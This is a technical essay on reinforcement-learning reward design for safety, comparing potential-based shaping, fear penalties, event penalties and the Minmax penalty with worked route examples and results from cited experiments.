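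Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this effect. Their agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward and no penalty. The potential was the negative of the agent's distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, the agent received a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava, compared with at most 0.12 for a step toward the goal.

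Without shaping, 22.5% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in the lava. The share was 53.3% with a potential based on straight-line distance and 28.9% with one based on the shortest path around the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat these comparisons as exploratory, but they had predicted the direction of the differences from their analysis.

Another experiment tested a danger potential directly by lowering the straight-line potential by about 0.12 in the cells next to the lava. The agents learned no faster, and 56.3% of early episodes ended in the lava. The lower potential increased the refund for stepping into the lava. It also discouraged the agents from approaching the gap, because the only safe way across runs right beside the lava.

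### An event penalty with an earlier warning

These agents had no penalty for dying. A designer who objects to the falls can add an event penalty, C, and use the potential only to give the agent earlier feedback about it. If C is larger than λ, the penalty outweighs the refund and a fall is never rewarded. The event penalty then determines which policy is optimal, and the potential affects only how the agent learns it.

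*Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the benefit with Cart-Pole. If the agent is penalized only for crashing, all other states look equally good until learning propagates the penalty back to the values of earlier states. A potential equal to the negative of the pole's angle from upright penalizes tipping immediately, without changing the optimal policy.

According to Ng and colleagues, the best potential is close to the optimal value function V*. If it equals V*, the best action in each state has an average shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. The agent then needs to look only one step ahead, but a designer who already knew V* would not need to train an agent.

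The danger part of the value function is a more modest target. Take some policy, and let p(s) be the true probability that it ends in catastrophe from state s. Without discounting, its value in state s is its expected task reward minus C × p(s). So the designer can use −C × p(s) as the potential, with 0 in all final states. The event penalty and the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ then add up to

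−C × [p(s′) − p(s)]

where p is 1 after a catastrophe and 0 after a safe ending. The agent pays for each increase in the probability of catastrophe and earns the same amount back for each decrease.

This danger term averages zero while the agent follows the policy, because the probability of catastrophe in the present state is by definition the average of the probabilities in the states that may come next. If the agent instead takes an action that raises that average by 5 percentage points, it loses an average of 0.05 × C on that move, while a safer action brings a gain.

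Suppose C is 30 and the policy takes the long route but would continue to the goal if it ever found itself on the short one. The probability of a fall is then 0 on the long route and 0.1 on the short route. An agent that turns onto the short route experiences the following danger terms:

| Move | If it reaches the goal | If it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Turn onto the short route | −3 | −3 |
| Later moves toward the edge | 0 | 0 |
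| Last move | +3 | −27 |
| Total | 0 | −30 |

The totals are the same as with an event penalty alone. But the agent now loses 3 every time it makes the risky turn, instead of losing 30 one time in ten at the very end. The last move averages zero, since 0.9 × 3 = 0.1 × 27. The short route is worth 12 − 3 = 9, so the long route is optimal. (An event penalty above 20 is enough for this.)

With discounting, the same approach works if the danger estimate discounts future catastrophes at the same rate as the agent discounts reward. Shithil and Liu's safety critic does this when γ_risk equals γ.

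An earlier warning helps algorithms such as Q-learning, which update their values after single moves. It doesn't help algorithms that compare policies by whole-episode totals, because shaping changes every episode's total by the same constant. Those algorithms still need as many episodes as before to detect the reward lost to rare accidents.

### Errors in the danger estimate

In practice, a fear model only estimates p(s), and training on balanced batches can greatly inflate the estimate. Such errors can make good policies look bad when fear is a penalty. With a potential, the agent gets back any reward it loses to a false alarm, so the errors can slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal.

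In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested how much error a learned potential can tolerate, although their potential measured progress instead of danger. They showed a small vision language model pairs of images from simulated robot-arm tasks and asked which image was closer to the goal. They then trained a potential on the model's answers, which were right 48% to 75% of the time, depending on the task.

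The learned potential sped up learning in all the tasks where the model's answers were better than chance. Adding a similarly learned signal directly to the task reward interfered with learning in three of the five main tasks. In a separate test, labels of a chosen accuracy replaced the model. The agent learned to open a door even when every label was wrong, although it learned more slowly early in training.

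This robustness means only that errors in the potential do not change which policy is optimal. It does not help with dangers missing from the model. If the potential is flat near an edge, the agent gets no early warning, though the reward still includes the event penalty if the agent falls.

### A different starting point for learning

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so it can only affect how learning proceeds. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that in Q-learning, the table-based method on which deep Q-networks build, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values.

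Imagine two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives only the task reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to the value of every action in state s. After a move from s to s′, each learner corrects its value by a fraction of the error, which is the difference between the learning target and the present value:

- With shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)
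- With a different start: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal, so both learners make the same correction, and by induction all their later corrections match too. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values within a state behaves identically for both learners. Such rules include always taking the best action, usually taking the best action but occasionally a random one, and choosing better actions with higher probability.

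A fixed danger potential thus amounts to initial pessimism about the danger zone, which experience gradually overwrites. When an action ends the episode, its target contains no later values. If each update closes a tenth of the gap to that target, the starting value keeps 10% of its weight after 22 updates and 1% after 44, when an initial −40 contributes only about −0.4 to the estimate. Earlier actions take longer because their targets include later values that are still too low.

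The agent never updates its value estimates for actions it doesn't try. An agent that tries the short route once, finds the zone's low values there and afterwards always takes the action that looks best may stay on the long route indefinitely. The theorem still holds, because it describes which policies are optimal, not whether the agent finds them. But this safety depends on a lack of exploration and disappears once the agent has tried the short route often enough.

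Wiewiora notes that when starting values are too pessimistic, the number of steps an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. High starting values avoid this in tasks without randomness. A danger potential could therefore make learning very slow if the only way to the goal leads through the zone.

In a neural network, a designer cannot simply set the starting value of each state, and training can later overwrite any value. The shaping reward may have an advantage over different starting values here, because it is part of every new learning target. Even if the network no longer predicts low values near the danger zone, its targets still include a drop of λ in reward when the agent moves back into the zone, provided that the fear model still classifies it as dangerous. A potential might therefore offer some protection against the Sisyphean curse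 without changing which policies are optimal. Researchers could test this by giving the same fear model to two agents, as a penalty for one and as a potential for the other.

### The humanoid benchmark

Jeon and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in 2023, using measures of posture instead of danger. They trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. All the agents received the same basic reward, which included a penalty of 100 for tipping too far, moving or spinning too fast, or colliding with their own bodies. One group also received direct rewards at every step for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 meters and well-aligned leg joints. Another group received the same three quantities as potentials, so its reward combined an event penalty with a potential.

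All three versions performed similarly, as measured by the basic reward. The agents with potentials learned only slightly faster and finished with slightly higher scores, but their results were more consistent. Their variance across ten training runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 for the basic reward alone.

Jeon and colleagues found the clearest difference between direct rewards and potentials when they varied the weight of each quantity from a tenth of its normal value to ten times that value. Heavily weighted direct rewards made the agents sacrifice the basic reward. The reward for an upright torso had the worst effect, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The potentials were far less sensitive to their weights, which matters for danger terms because the right value of λ is rarely obvious in advance.

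The direct rewards also changed what the robot learned to do. Its average height with them was 0.596 meters, almost exactly the target, compared with 0.639 meters with potentials. Agents trained with only the basic reward often ran with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of added reward corrected this. A potential can therefore visibly affect a trained robot, presumably because training stops before the agent reaches the optimum.

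The benchmark is not an exact test of the theorem. Discounting the potentials made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues left discounting out of the shaping term but kept it for the rest of the reward. This change technically gives up the invariance guarantee.

### Why equally valid potentials differ in usefulness

The theorem applies to all potentials, but some speed up learning much more than others. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) traces part of the difference to the agent's starting values. If all values start at Q₀, trying an action for the first time raises its value only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. A good potential should put the shaped rewards for helpful moves above this threshold and those for harmful moves below it.

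Even the ideal potential, Φ = V*, can fail this test. On a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose values started at −1 or 1 did not find a good policy within 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than the right one, while starting at −1 lets the agent settle for whichever poor action it tries early. Agents that started at 0 found a good policy quickly but took much longer to follow it reliably, and starting at 0.01 solved that problem.

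Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state can correct such a mismatch. It changes the reward for every move between non-final states by the same amount and keeps those states in the same order. To show how the choice of constant matters for danger potentials, the table compares two versions with a discount factor of 0.99. Both lower the potential by 40 in the danger zone and leave the optimal policies unchanged.

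| Move | −40 in the zone, 0 outside | 0 in the zone, 40 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Between safe states | 0 | −0.4 |
| Into the zone | −39.6 | −40 |
| Within the zone | +0.4 | 0 |
| Out of the zone to a safe state | +40 | +39.6 |
| Fall from the zone | +40 | 0 |
| Reach the goal from a safe state | 0 | −40 |

The version on the left rewards an agent that is just starting to learn for staying in danger and for falling. The version on the right removes both rewards but penalizes the agent for every safe step and for finishing the task safely. No constant added to the potential removes all of these effects, because the final states must keep a potential of 0.

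Müller and Kudenko's 2025 experiments showed both the benefit and this side effect. In a grid world that gave a reward only at the goal, agents found the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched their starting values. When every step carried a penalty of 1, some runs with the matching constant succeeded very quickly, while others kept returning to states where a time limit had once ended an episode. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, agents solved the task reliably with only two of the tested constants.

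The choice of potential also matters. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, the average success rate over training was 56% without shaping, 84% with the shortest-path potential and 45% with straight-line distance, which can lead the agent up to the lava instead of to the gap. But in a task with walls instead of lava and a narrower field of view, 3 of 10 agents using the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all the agents without shaping learned. Adding a constant did not solve the problem, and its cause is still unknown.

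Learned potentials have had mixed results too. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own value estimates as the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that this helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. *RECREG* (2026) tested two potential-based methods for teaching agents to follow safety rules. With one learning algorithm, the first method destabilized training until the agent settled on the safest possible policy, which earned no reward, while the second improved both safety and task performance.

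## The view that the penalty should change the optimal policy

Policy invariance is useful only if the designer wants to keep the task-optimal policy. A designer who cannot accept one fall in ten trips, as in the route example, can regard that policy as the mistake. Such a designer adds the penalty to make a different policy optimal, and accepts any loss of task return that comes with correcting the reward.

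The designer needs to know how large the penalty must be for every optimal policy to be safe. In the route example, an event penalty of exactly 20 makes the short and long routes tie at 10, so training could produce either. Any penalty above 20 is enough, but finding this threshold requires knowing every route and its risk. Several researchers have looked for penalties that work without this knowledge.

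### A sufficient penalty when outcomes are certain

Thomas and colleagues found one for deterministic tasks, in which an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Their agent can pass a point of no return some time before the violation, like the car going too fast to stop. H is the largest possible number of steps between that point and the violation. After the violation, the agent receives a reward of −C at every step forever.

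The proof compares the best unsafe outcome with the worst safe one:

1. An agent that passes the point of no return collects at most the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and then −C forever. Its discounted return is at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ).
2. An agent that stays safe collects at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, for a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ).
3. Safe actions are therefore always better than unsafe ones if the second quantity is larger than the first, which is the case when

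C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the condition becomes C > 1/γᴴ − 1. With γ = 0.99, it gives the following minimum penalties:

| Longest delay (H) | Penalty per step (C) | Total penalty at the violation | The same total seen H steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 | 63 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 | 99 |

The last column never exceeds 100, the most an agent can earn by collecting a reward of 1 at every step. The penalty itself has no such limit, because the agent discounts it when making the relevant decision. A penalty 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size.

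The exponent in the proof should be H + 1, because the agent can also collect a reward on the move that takes it past the point of no return. With γ = 0.99, this correction raises 1/γᴴ by only about 1%.

### Why an earlier penalty can be smaller

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, found the same exponential growth for a penalty applied once, at the moment of failure. In one of their examples, a robot drives on a shelf and breaks if it falls to the ground. The badly designed reward subtracts 1 per unit of time on the shelf and adds 1 per unit of time while the robot is falling. Suppose the robot needs five time units to cross the shelf and rewards shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7, per time unit. Their formula then gives a minimum penalty of 4.4 if the fall lasts one time unit and 295 if it lasts five.

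Their advice is to penalize the earliest state from which failure is certain. A fear penalty can do this. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the danger estimate F is 1 in exactly the states past the point of no return, including the catastrophe, and 0 elsewhere. With a penalty weight λ just above 1, every step from the fatal move onward brings a negative reward, while a safe agent never receives less than 0. The safe choice is therefore better however long the catastrophe takes to arrive. At H = 500, a weight just above 1 does the work of a C of 151. (If task rewards can be negative, the penalty must also continue after the catastrophe. Otherwise the agent could gain by ending the episode early.)

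This result depends on an accurate danger estimate. If F misses the first hundred doomed states, the agent can collect task reward in them before the penalty begins, and the discounting problem partly returns. If F marks states from which the agent could still turn back, the penalty discourages some safe behavior.

The necessary penalty also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the satellite earned a reward of 1 at its target orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough, because failing never helped it earn the reward. When it was instead rewarded for being near the right height, regardless of its speed, the minimum penalty rose to 111. The minimum was 136 for a reward that discouraged high speeds and thruster use.

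### Tests on simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues built their bound into an algorithm that learns to predict how the robot moves. The agent simulates 10 steps ahead from states it has visited, and these simulated steps make up 90% of each training batch. It can therefore learn about falls from its predictions without having to fall each time.

They tested the algorithm in the physics simulator MuJoCo on a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah," a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The robots received reward for moving forward, minus a small amount for effort. An episode ended if the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, its head touched the ground. The researchers removed the bonus for staying upright that the hopper, ant and humanoid tasks usually include, so that the task reward would not already include safety.

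The experiments used γ = 0.99 and H = 10 throughout, with C calculated from the highest and lowest rewards observed so far. With these settings, −C must be below the lowest task reward by about 11% of the reward range, so the penalty is mild at each step, but it continues forever.

The algorithm matched or exceeded the return of four earlier safe-learning methods with far fewer violations, averaged over five runs per task. One of the four used a form of fear penalty, lowering the reward according to a safety critic's predicted risk. The researchers chose the penalty's weight from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, using 10 for three robots and 1 for the ant. None of the four methods learned a model of the robot's movement, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

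A better test of the penalty is a comparison with the same algorithm at C = 0, which learned about as quickly but caused more violations. When the researchers fixed C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, and reward grew more slowly. They published these results as curves, without exact counts.

The theoretical guarantee does not fully cover the algorithm they tested. Their proof for learned models assumes that the agent plans for the worst of several predictions. In practice this made the agent too cautious to explore well, so they used the average prediction instead. The proof also requires H to be at least as long as the true delay, which they did not know. They set H to 10 because it worked slightly better than 5.

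### Why randomness makes the problem harder

In a deterministic task, an agent can avoid catastrophe either completely or not at all, but when outcomes are partly random, it may have to choose between two risks. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketched an extension in which an action counts as unsafe if the probability of a later violation is at least p, even if the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards. They looked for a penalty large enough that an optimal agent would always prefer an action with a risk below p.

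Their formula divides by qγᴴ − p, where q is the minimum probability that an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps. They note that q cannot exceed p, so the divisor is negative. This reverses the inequality, and when rewards are between 0 and 1, no positive C satisfies it.

No formula of this kind can work, because a sufficient penalty depends on how close together the available risks can be. Suppose p is 50%, one action has a risk of 49.9%, and another has a risk of 50% but earns 1 more in task reward. The agent prefers the first action only if the event penalty is above 1,000. If the risks differ by a tenth as much, the penalty must be ten times larger.

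### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, included this gap in what they call the Minmax penalty. They define a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of catastrophe from every state, even if it cannot reduce that probability to zero. Their tasks have no discounting, and every episode must end in either a safe goal or an unsafe state. The penalty depends on two properties of the environment:

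- The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, from any starting state and under any policy that eventually ends it.
- The controllability, written κ here, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For two policies, take the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. Controllability is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

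The reward for entering an unsafe state is then

−(r_max − r_min) · D/κ

or r_min, if that is lower. If a policy is not safe, switching to a safer one reduces the probability of catastrophe by at least κ in some state. The switch costs at most (r_max − r_min) · D in task reward, provided that the range of rewards includes 0. When κ times the penalty exceeds this amount, the switch always pays.

The definition of controllability needs a small correction. In the route example, the long route and declining are equally safe, so κ would be 0 and the penalty infinite. The argument works if κ is the smallest nonzero difference in safety between policies, which is 0.1 in this example.

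Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a chain of four states. From the start, one action leads to an intermediate state with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state with probability p. The other action reverses these probabilities. From the intermediate state, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − p per step and otherwise stays where it is. Each step gives a reward of −1.

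When p = 0, the agent can finish safely in two steps or enter the unsafe state in one. If entering the unsafe state gives the usual step reward of −1, the agent gets a higher return by entering it. It prefers the safe route once the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2, which matches the formula.

### Is a smaller penalty always unsafe?

According to the theorem in the 2023 paper, every optimal policy is safe if the reward for catastrophe is below the Minmax value, and if it is above that value, optimal policies are unsafe regardless of the task reward. The second claim is false, and the chain provides counterexamples.

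The true threshold for the chain is −1 − 1/(1 − p), and the agent prefers the safer action whenever the reward for catastrophe is below it. Entering the unsafe state ends the episode at once, while the route through the intermediate state gives a reward of −1 for the first step and a total of −1/(1 − p) on average for the rest.

| Randomness (p) | Controllability (κ) | Diameter (D) | Minmax reward | True threshold |
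|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | −4 | −2.3 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 2 | −20 | −2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | −12.5 | −11 |

At p = 0.45, a reward of −3 for catastrophe makes the safer action optimal, even though it is a much milder penalty than the Minmax value. The Minmax formula combines the largest possible gain in task reward with the smallest possible improvement in safety, and these two extremes need not occur together. The resulting penalty is therefore large enough, but it can be larger than necessary.

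The gap is larger in the route example. Rewards range from −1 to 19 per move, the longest option takes 10 moves and the controllability is 0.1, so the formula sets the reward for falling at −2,000. But any reward below −21 would make the long route optimal.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) changed the claim in a poster version of *ROSARL*. They define the Minmax penalty there as the smallest penalty that leads to safe optimal policies for all task rewards, and use diameter and controllability only to set lower and upper bounds on it. They also report that calculating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do so efficiently for every large problem.

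### Learning the penalty during training

The algorithm avoids this calculation. Its penalty for entering an unsafe state is the difference between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far. This penalty leaves out controllability, but in a random environment each accidental catastrophe lowers the estimated values, which widens the difference and increases the penalty. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the work, is built around this rule, which has no settings to tune.

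In the 2023 experiments, an agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal with a reward of 1 while avoiding lava. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and a random action replaced the chosen one 25% of the time. The researchers trained agents for 10,000 episodes with fixed penalties from 0 to 5 and averaged the results over 70 runs. Agents with small penalties often ended up in the lava, while those with large penalties took longer to learn. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. It also grew when the researchers made the agent's movements more random.

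Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran a harder test in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot had to reach a series of goals, and any collision with a hazard ended the episode. They added their penalty to a standard algorithm, TRPO, and compared it with plain TRPO and two methods that limit the expected cost of violations, with that limit set to zero. They ran each method 10 times. The other methods earned high returns but kept colliding at a relatively high rate. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions but also lowered returns, partly because the robot earned reward for moving toward the goal and now took longer routes around hazards.

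These results suggest that a large enough event penalty can change a trained agent's behavior as intended. But in the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, catastrophes still occurred at a steady rate even with a penalty larger than any possible return. Making the safe policy optimal does not ensure that a neural network will learn and keep following it. Massiani and colleagues do not settle whether a finite penalty is enough when a network only approximates the value function.

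### Penalties for very rare accidents

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car learning to overtake. If the accident penalty is too small, a reckless policy can have a higher expected return than a careful one because it completes more maneuvers. But when accidents are rare, a penalty large enough to prevent this makes the return very noisy.

A common way to reduce such noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from each return before updating the policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this only shifts the problem to estimating the baseline, which the learner has to do from the same erratic returns.

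A fear penalty reduces the noise by applying to something more common than accidents. A penalty on an event with probability p must be m/p to lower the average return by m, and the variance of the return is then about m²/p. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million accident, m was 10 and the learner needed about 100 million trips to estimate the average return.

Now suppose that one trip in a thousand includes a near miss, and one near miss in a thousand ends in an accident. A penalty of 10,000 for each near miss lowers the average return by the same 10. The variance is a thousand times smaller, so about 100,000 trips are enough. A potential would not reduce the variance that the large, rare accident penalty adds to whole-trip returns.

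The saving has two drawbacks. Someone still has to train the danger estimate, which requires examples of accidents. A danger buffer lets the learner reuse each example many times, and simulations or past records can supply more, but examples remain scarce. The penalty also applies to the 999 near misses in a thousand that end well, so it discourages even harmless kinds of near miss. Supporters of this view may welcome that as a safety margin, while critics can object that it reduces task return.

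Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep safety out of the reward. In their design, the learned policy chooses goals such as a target speed, a lane position and which cars to let pass. A planner that does not learn then looks for a path that fits these goals, rejecting any that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a related approach, in which a safety filter monitors the agent during training and use. It reports that on Safety Gymnasium tasks, the filtered agents had no violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered ones.

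A filter also changes which policy is optimal, since it removes some of the available actions. It needs no penalty weight, but the designer must be able to recognize unsafe actions before the agent takes them. A penalty is more useful when the designer can't recognize all of them in advance and the agent has to learn about the rest from experience.

### What the agent may give up for safety

One objection is that an agent that minimizes the probability of catastrophe above all else may give up all its task return. In the route example with the long route closed, the agent declines the task once the event penalty exceeds 120. If the chance of a fall were one in a million instead of one in ten, an agent that minimized this chance would still decline, even though the expected return of the short route would be about 14.

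For deterministic tasks, the reply is that the penalty has a limited effect. Thomas et al. and Massiani et al. both assume that the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid catastrophe with certainty. A safe policy then never incurs the penalty. Once the penalty is large enough to rule out unsafe policies, the optimum is the safe policy with the highest task return, and increasing the penalty further does not change it. The loss is the difference in task return between the best policy and the best safe one, which can be the whole task return if the only safe behavior is to stand still.

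In the Minmax proof, the description of the task rules out refusal. Every safe ending counts as a goal, and a policy that never ends the episode has an infinitely negative value. In the lava grid, the reward of −0.1 per step makes waiting forever worse than anything else. If the designer added an exit for declining the task, it would count as a safe goal too, and an agent with the Minmax penalty would take it whenever that reduced the risk of landing in the lava.

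Requiring the agent to finish the task does not fully solve this problem. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that there may be no optimal policy when an agent must maximize reward and be certain to reach a target. For example, if an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it waits before going to the target, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever never reaches the target.

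Their own method is for aircraft that switch between an untrusted controller and a safer backup. It changes the reward so that, if the best policy under the new reward has a value of at least 0, that policy is certain to be safe and is also the best safe policy under the original reward. A negative value gives no such guarantee and is a sign to the designer that a safe policy may not exist. The backup controller also reduces the downside of caution, since the aircraft keeps flying when the untrusted controller is switched off.

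In *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) likewise give a cautious agent a fallback, a safe mentor that takes over when the agent's predicted value drops below a fixed threshold. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large negative reward is possible. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids new strategies that could plausibly lead to such a negative reward, even though it has never received one.

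A designer might instead want to allow a small amount of risk, but Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty alone is poorly suited to this. In the route example, an agent that may fall at most 5% of the time gets its best return, 11, by choosing each route half the time. No event penalty reliably produces this policy. With a penalty below 20, the agent always takes the short route. Above 20 it always takes the long one, and at exactly 20 every mixture is equally good. A designer who wants a fixed level of risk has to impose it as a separate constraint.

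An event penalty is better suited to setting how much task return the agent should give up to avoid a fall. Taking the long route lowers task return by 2 and the chance of a fall by 10 percentage points, which is a loss of 20 per fall avoided. Declining when the long route is closed loses 120 per fall avoided. With an event penalty of 50, the agent therefore takes the long route when it is open and the short route when it is not. With the Minmax penalty of about 2,000, it would decline when the long route is closed.

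## When the change in behavior is permanent and when it only speeds learning

A danger term has a permanent effect if it changes which policies are optimal under the agent's reward at the end of training. Otherwise it affects only how quickly and reliably the agent finds the policies that were already optimal. The invariance theorem shows that potential-based terms leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. But a designer usually has a single environment and wants to know whether a particular penalty changes the optimal policies there.

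### A test for a known environment

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave an exact condition. For each state, list the actions that are optimal under the original reward. A new reward R′ preserves the set of optimal policies if and only if some function of the state, Ψ, satisfies

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

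for every state s and action a, with equality for exactly the actions on the list.

Only the optimal value function under the new reward can satisfy this condition, so the designer solves the task again with the new reward and checks that every state has the same best actions as before. The proof covers finite tasks with a discount factor below 1. The same check works without discounting in the route example because the route always ends.

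A potential-based penalty always satisfies the condition, with Ψ = V* − Φ, because it shifts the optimal values of all actions in a state by the same amount.

A fear penalty passes in some tasks and fails in others. These are the returns in the route example, with a fear horizon of 3:

| Added term | Short route | Long route | Same best route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential, any λ | 12 | 10 | Yes |
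| Fear penalty, λ = 0.5 | 10.5 | 10 | Yes |
| Fear penalty, λ = 1 | 9 | 10 | No |
| Event penalty, C = 10 | 11 | 10 | Yes |
| Event penalty, C = 30 | 9 | 10 | No |

A fear penalty is sure to preserve the optimal policies at every weight only if no other policy visits the danger zone less often than they do. The clearest case is a task where optimal behavior never enters the zone. If it does enter, a small enough penalty may still preserve the optimal policies, but a large one changes which policies are optimal as soon as another policy's fewer visits make up for its lower task return.

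If the long route took 8 moves instead of 10, both routes would have a task return of 12, and any positive weight would make the short route worse. In the special case where several policies tie for the highest task return, a small fear penalty leaves only those with the fewest zone visits optimal. The penalty fails the test because it shrinks the set of optimal policies, but the agent loses no task return.

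The condition also applies to states that an optimal agent never reaches. Suppose an event penalty of 30 has already made the long route optimal, and a gust of wind pushes the agent onto the short one, 3 steps from the edge. Continuing to the goal from there gives a return of 12. A fear penalty subtracts 2λ for the two danger-zone states ahead. If the agent can also stop where it is for a return of 0, it will stop when λ exceeds 6. The penalty leaves the planned route unchanged but changes what the agent does after an accident. Skalse and colleagues also give a weaker condition that preserves only the paths optimal agents take.

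Passing the test in one environment doesn't guarantee passing it in another. For example, a designer could replace an event penalty of 50 with a fixed penalty of 5 on the last move of the short route without changing the optimal policies, because a 10% chance of falling makes the average penalty 5. But if repairs to the path later reduce the risk to 1%, an agent with the event penalty will switch to the short route, which is now worth 13.3. With the fixed penalty, the short route is worth only 8.8, so the agent will keep taking the detour. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the environment's transition probabilities change, substitutions of this kind can make any policy look optimal. A danger estimate learned in a simulator carries a similar risk, since it contains the simulator's accident rates.

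### Weights that rise and weights that fade

If the penalty weight changes during training, only its final value determines which policies are optimal. Intrinsic fear raises the weight from zero to its full value and then keeps it there. In the route example with k = 3, a weight that rises to 40 over 1,000 moves passes the threshold of 2/3 on the 17th move. The optimal policy changes at that point, and the change is as permanent as if the weight had been 40 from the start.

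Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, do the opposite. Their method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone and trains two value functions. One, Q, predicts the task reward. The other, Φ, predicts the total of any extra signal that the designer wants to use as advice, with its sign reversed. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

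Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after every episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent chooses by task reward alone.

If the advice is a fear penalty with λ = 1, the short route scores 12 − 3ξ and the long route scores 10. The agent prefers the long route until ξ drops below 2/3, a third of the way through the fade. Then, if its value estimates are accurate, it goes back to the short route and falls one time in ten.

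Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a four-cell grid with misleading advice that rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal, and the agent still found the optimal policy. With helpful advice, the agent learned faster than one without advice on a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart-Pole. However, they chose how quickly the advice's weight faded to suit the advice. On the four-cell grid, the weight reached zero after 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. That choice is harder for a designer who doesn't know how good the danger estimate is.

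Fading can also fail in harder tasks. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are so rare that agents need a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) faded this bonus to zero by the middle of training. Scores were good at first, but they dropped quickly as the bonus's weight approached zero and never recovered. Removing the bonus restored the original optimum, but the agent could not find or hold on to it. The setup differed slightly from Behboudian and colleagues' method because the bonus was part of the reward during training, so the agent had to relearn its values as the bonus shrank.

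Fading out the fear penalty suits a designer who wants it only as early guidance and whose task reward already contains a large enough event penalty. If the fear penalty is the only reason the agent avoids the edge, the protection ends when the penalty's weight reaches zero. A network that keeps learning may also start approaching the edge again at that point, because the reward no longer counteracts forgetting.

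### Time limits

A potential is neutral only if its terms cancel, and common programming choices can prevent this. One is a time limit. If training stops an episode after T steps and the final state keeps its potential, the shaped return still contains γᵀΦ(s_T). The agent's policy influences where it is at step T, so, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out, maximizing the shaped return is no longer the same as maximizing the original one. With a potential of −10 in the danger zone and γ = 0.99, an agent that is in the zone when time runs out has the following penalty left over:

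| Time limit (steps) | Leftover penalty |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 3.7 |
| 324 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar limited episodes in their grid worlds to 324 steps, at which point less than 4% of the potential remained. The leftover potential is a bigger concern in short episodes. It also depends on any constant the designer adds to the potential. If the potential is 0 in the zone and 10 outside, an agent gets a bonus of 3.7 for still being outside the zone at step 100 but none if it has already reached the goal, so it has an incentive to stall.

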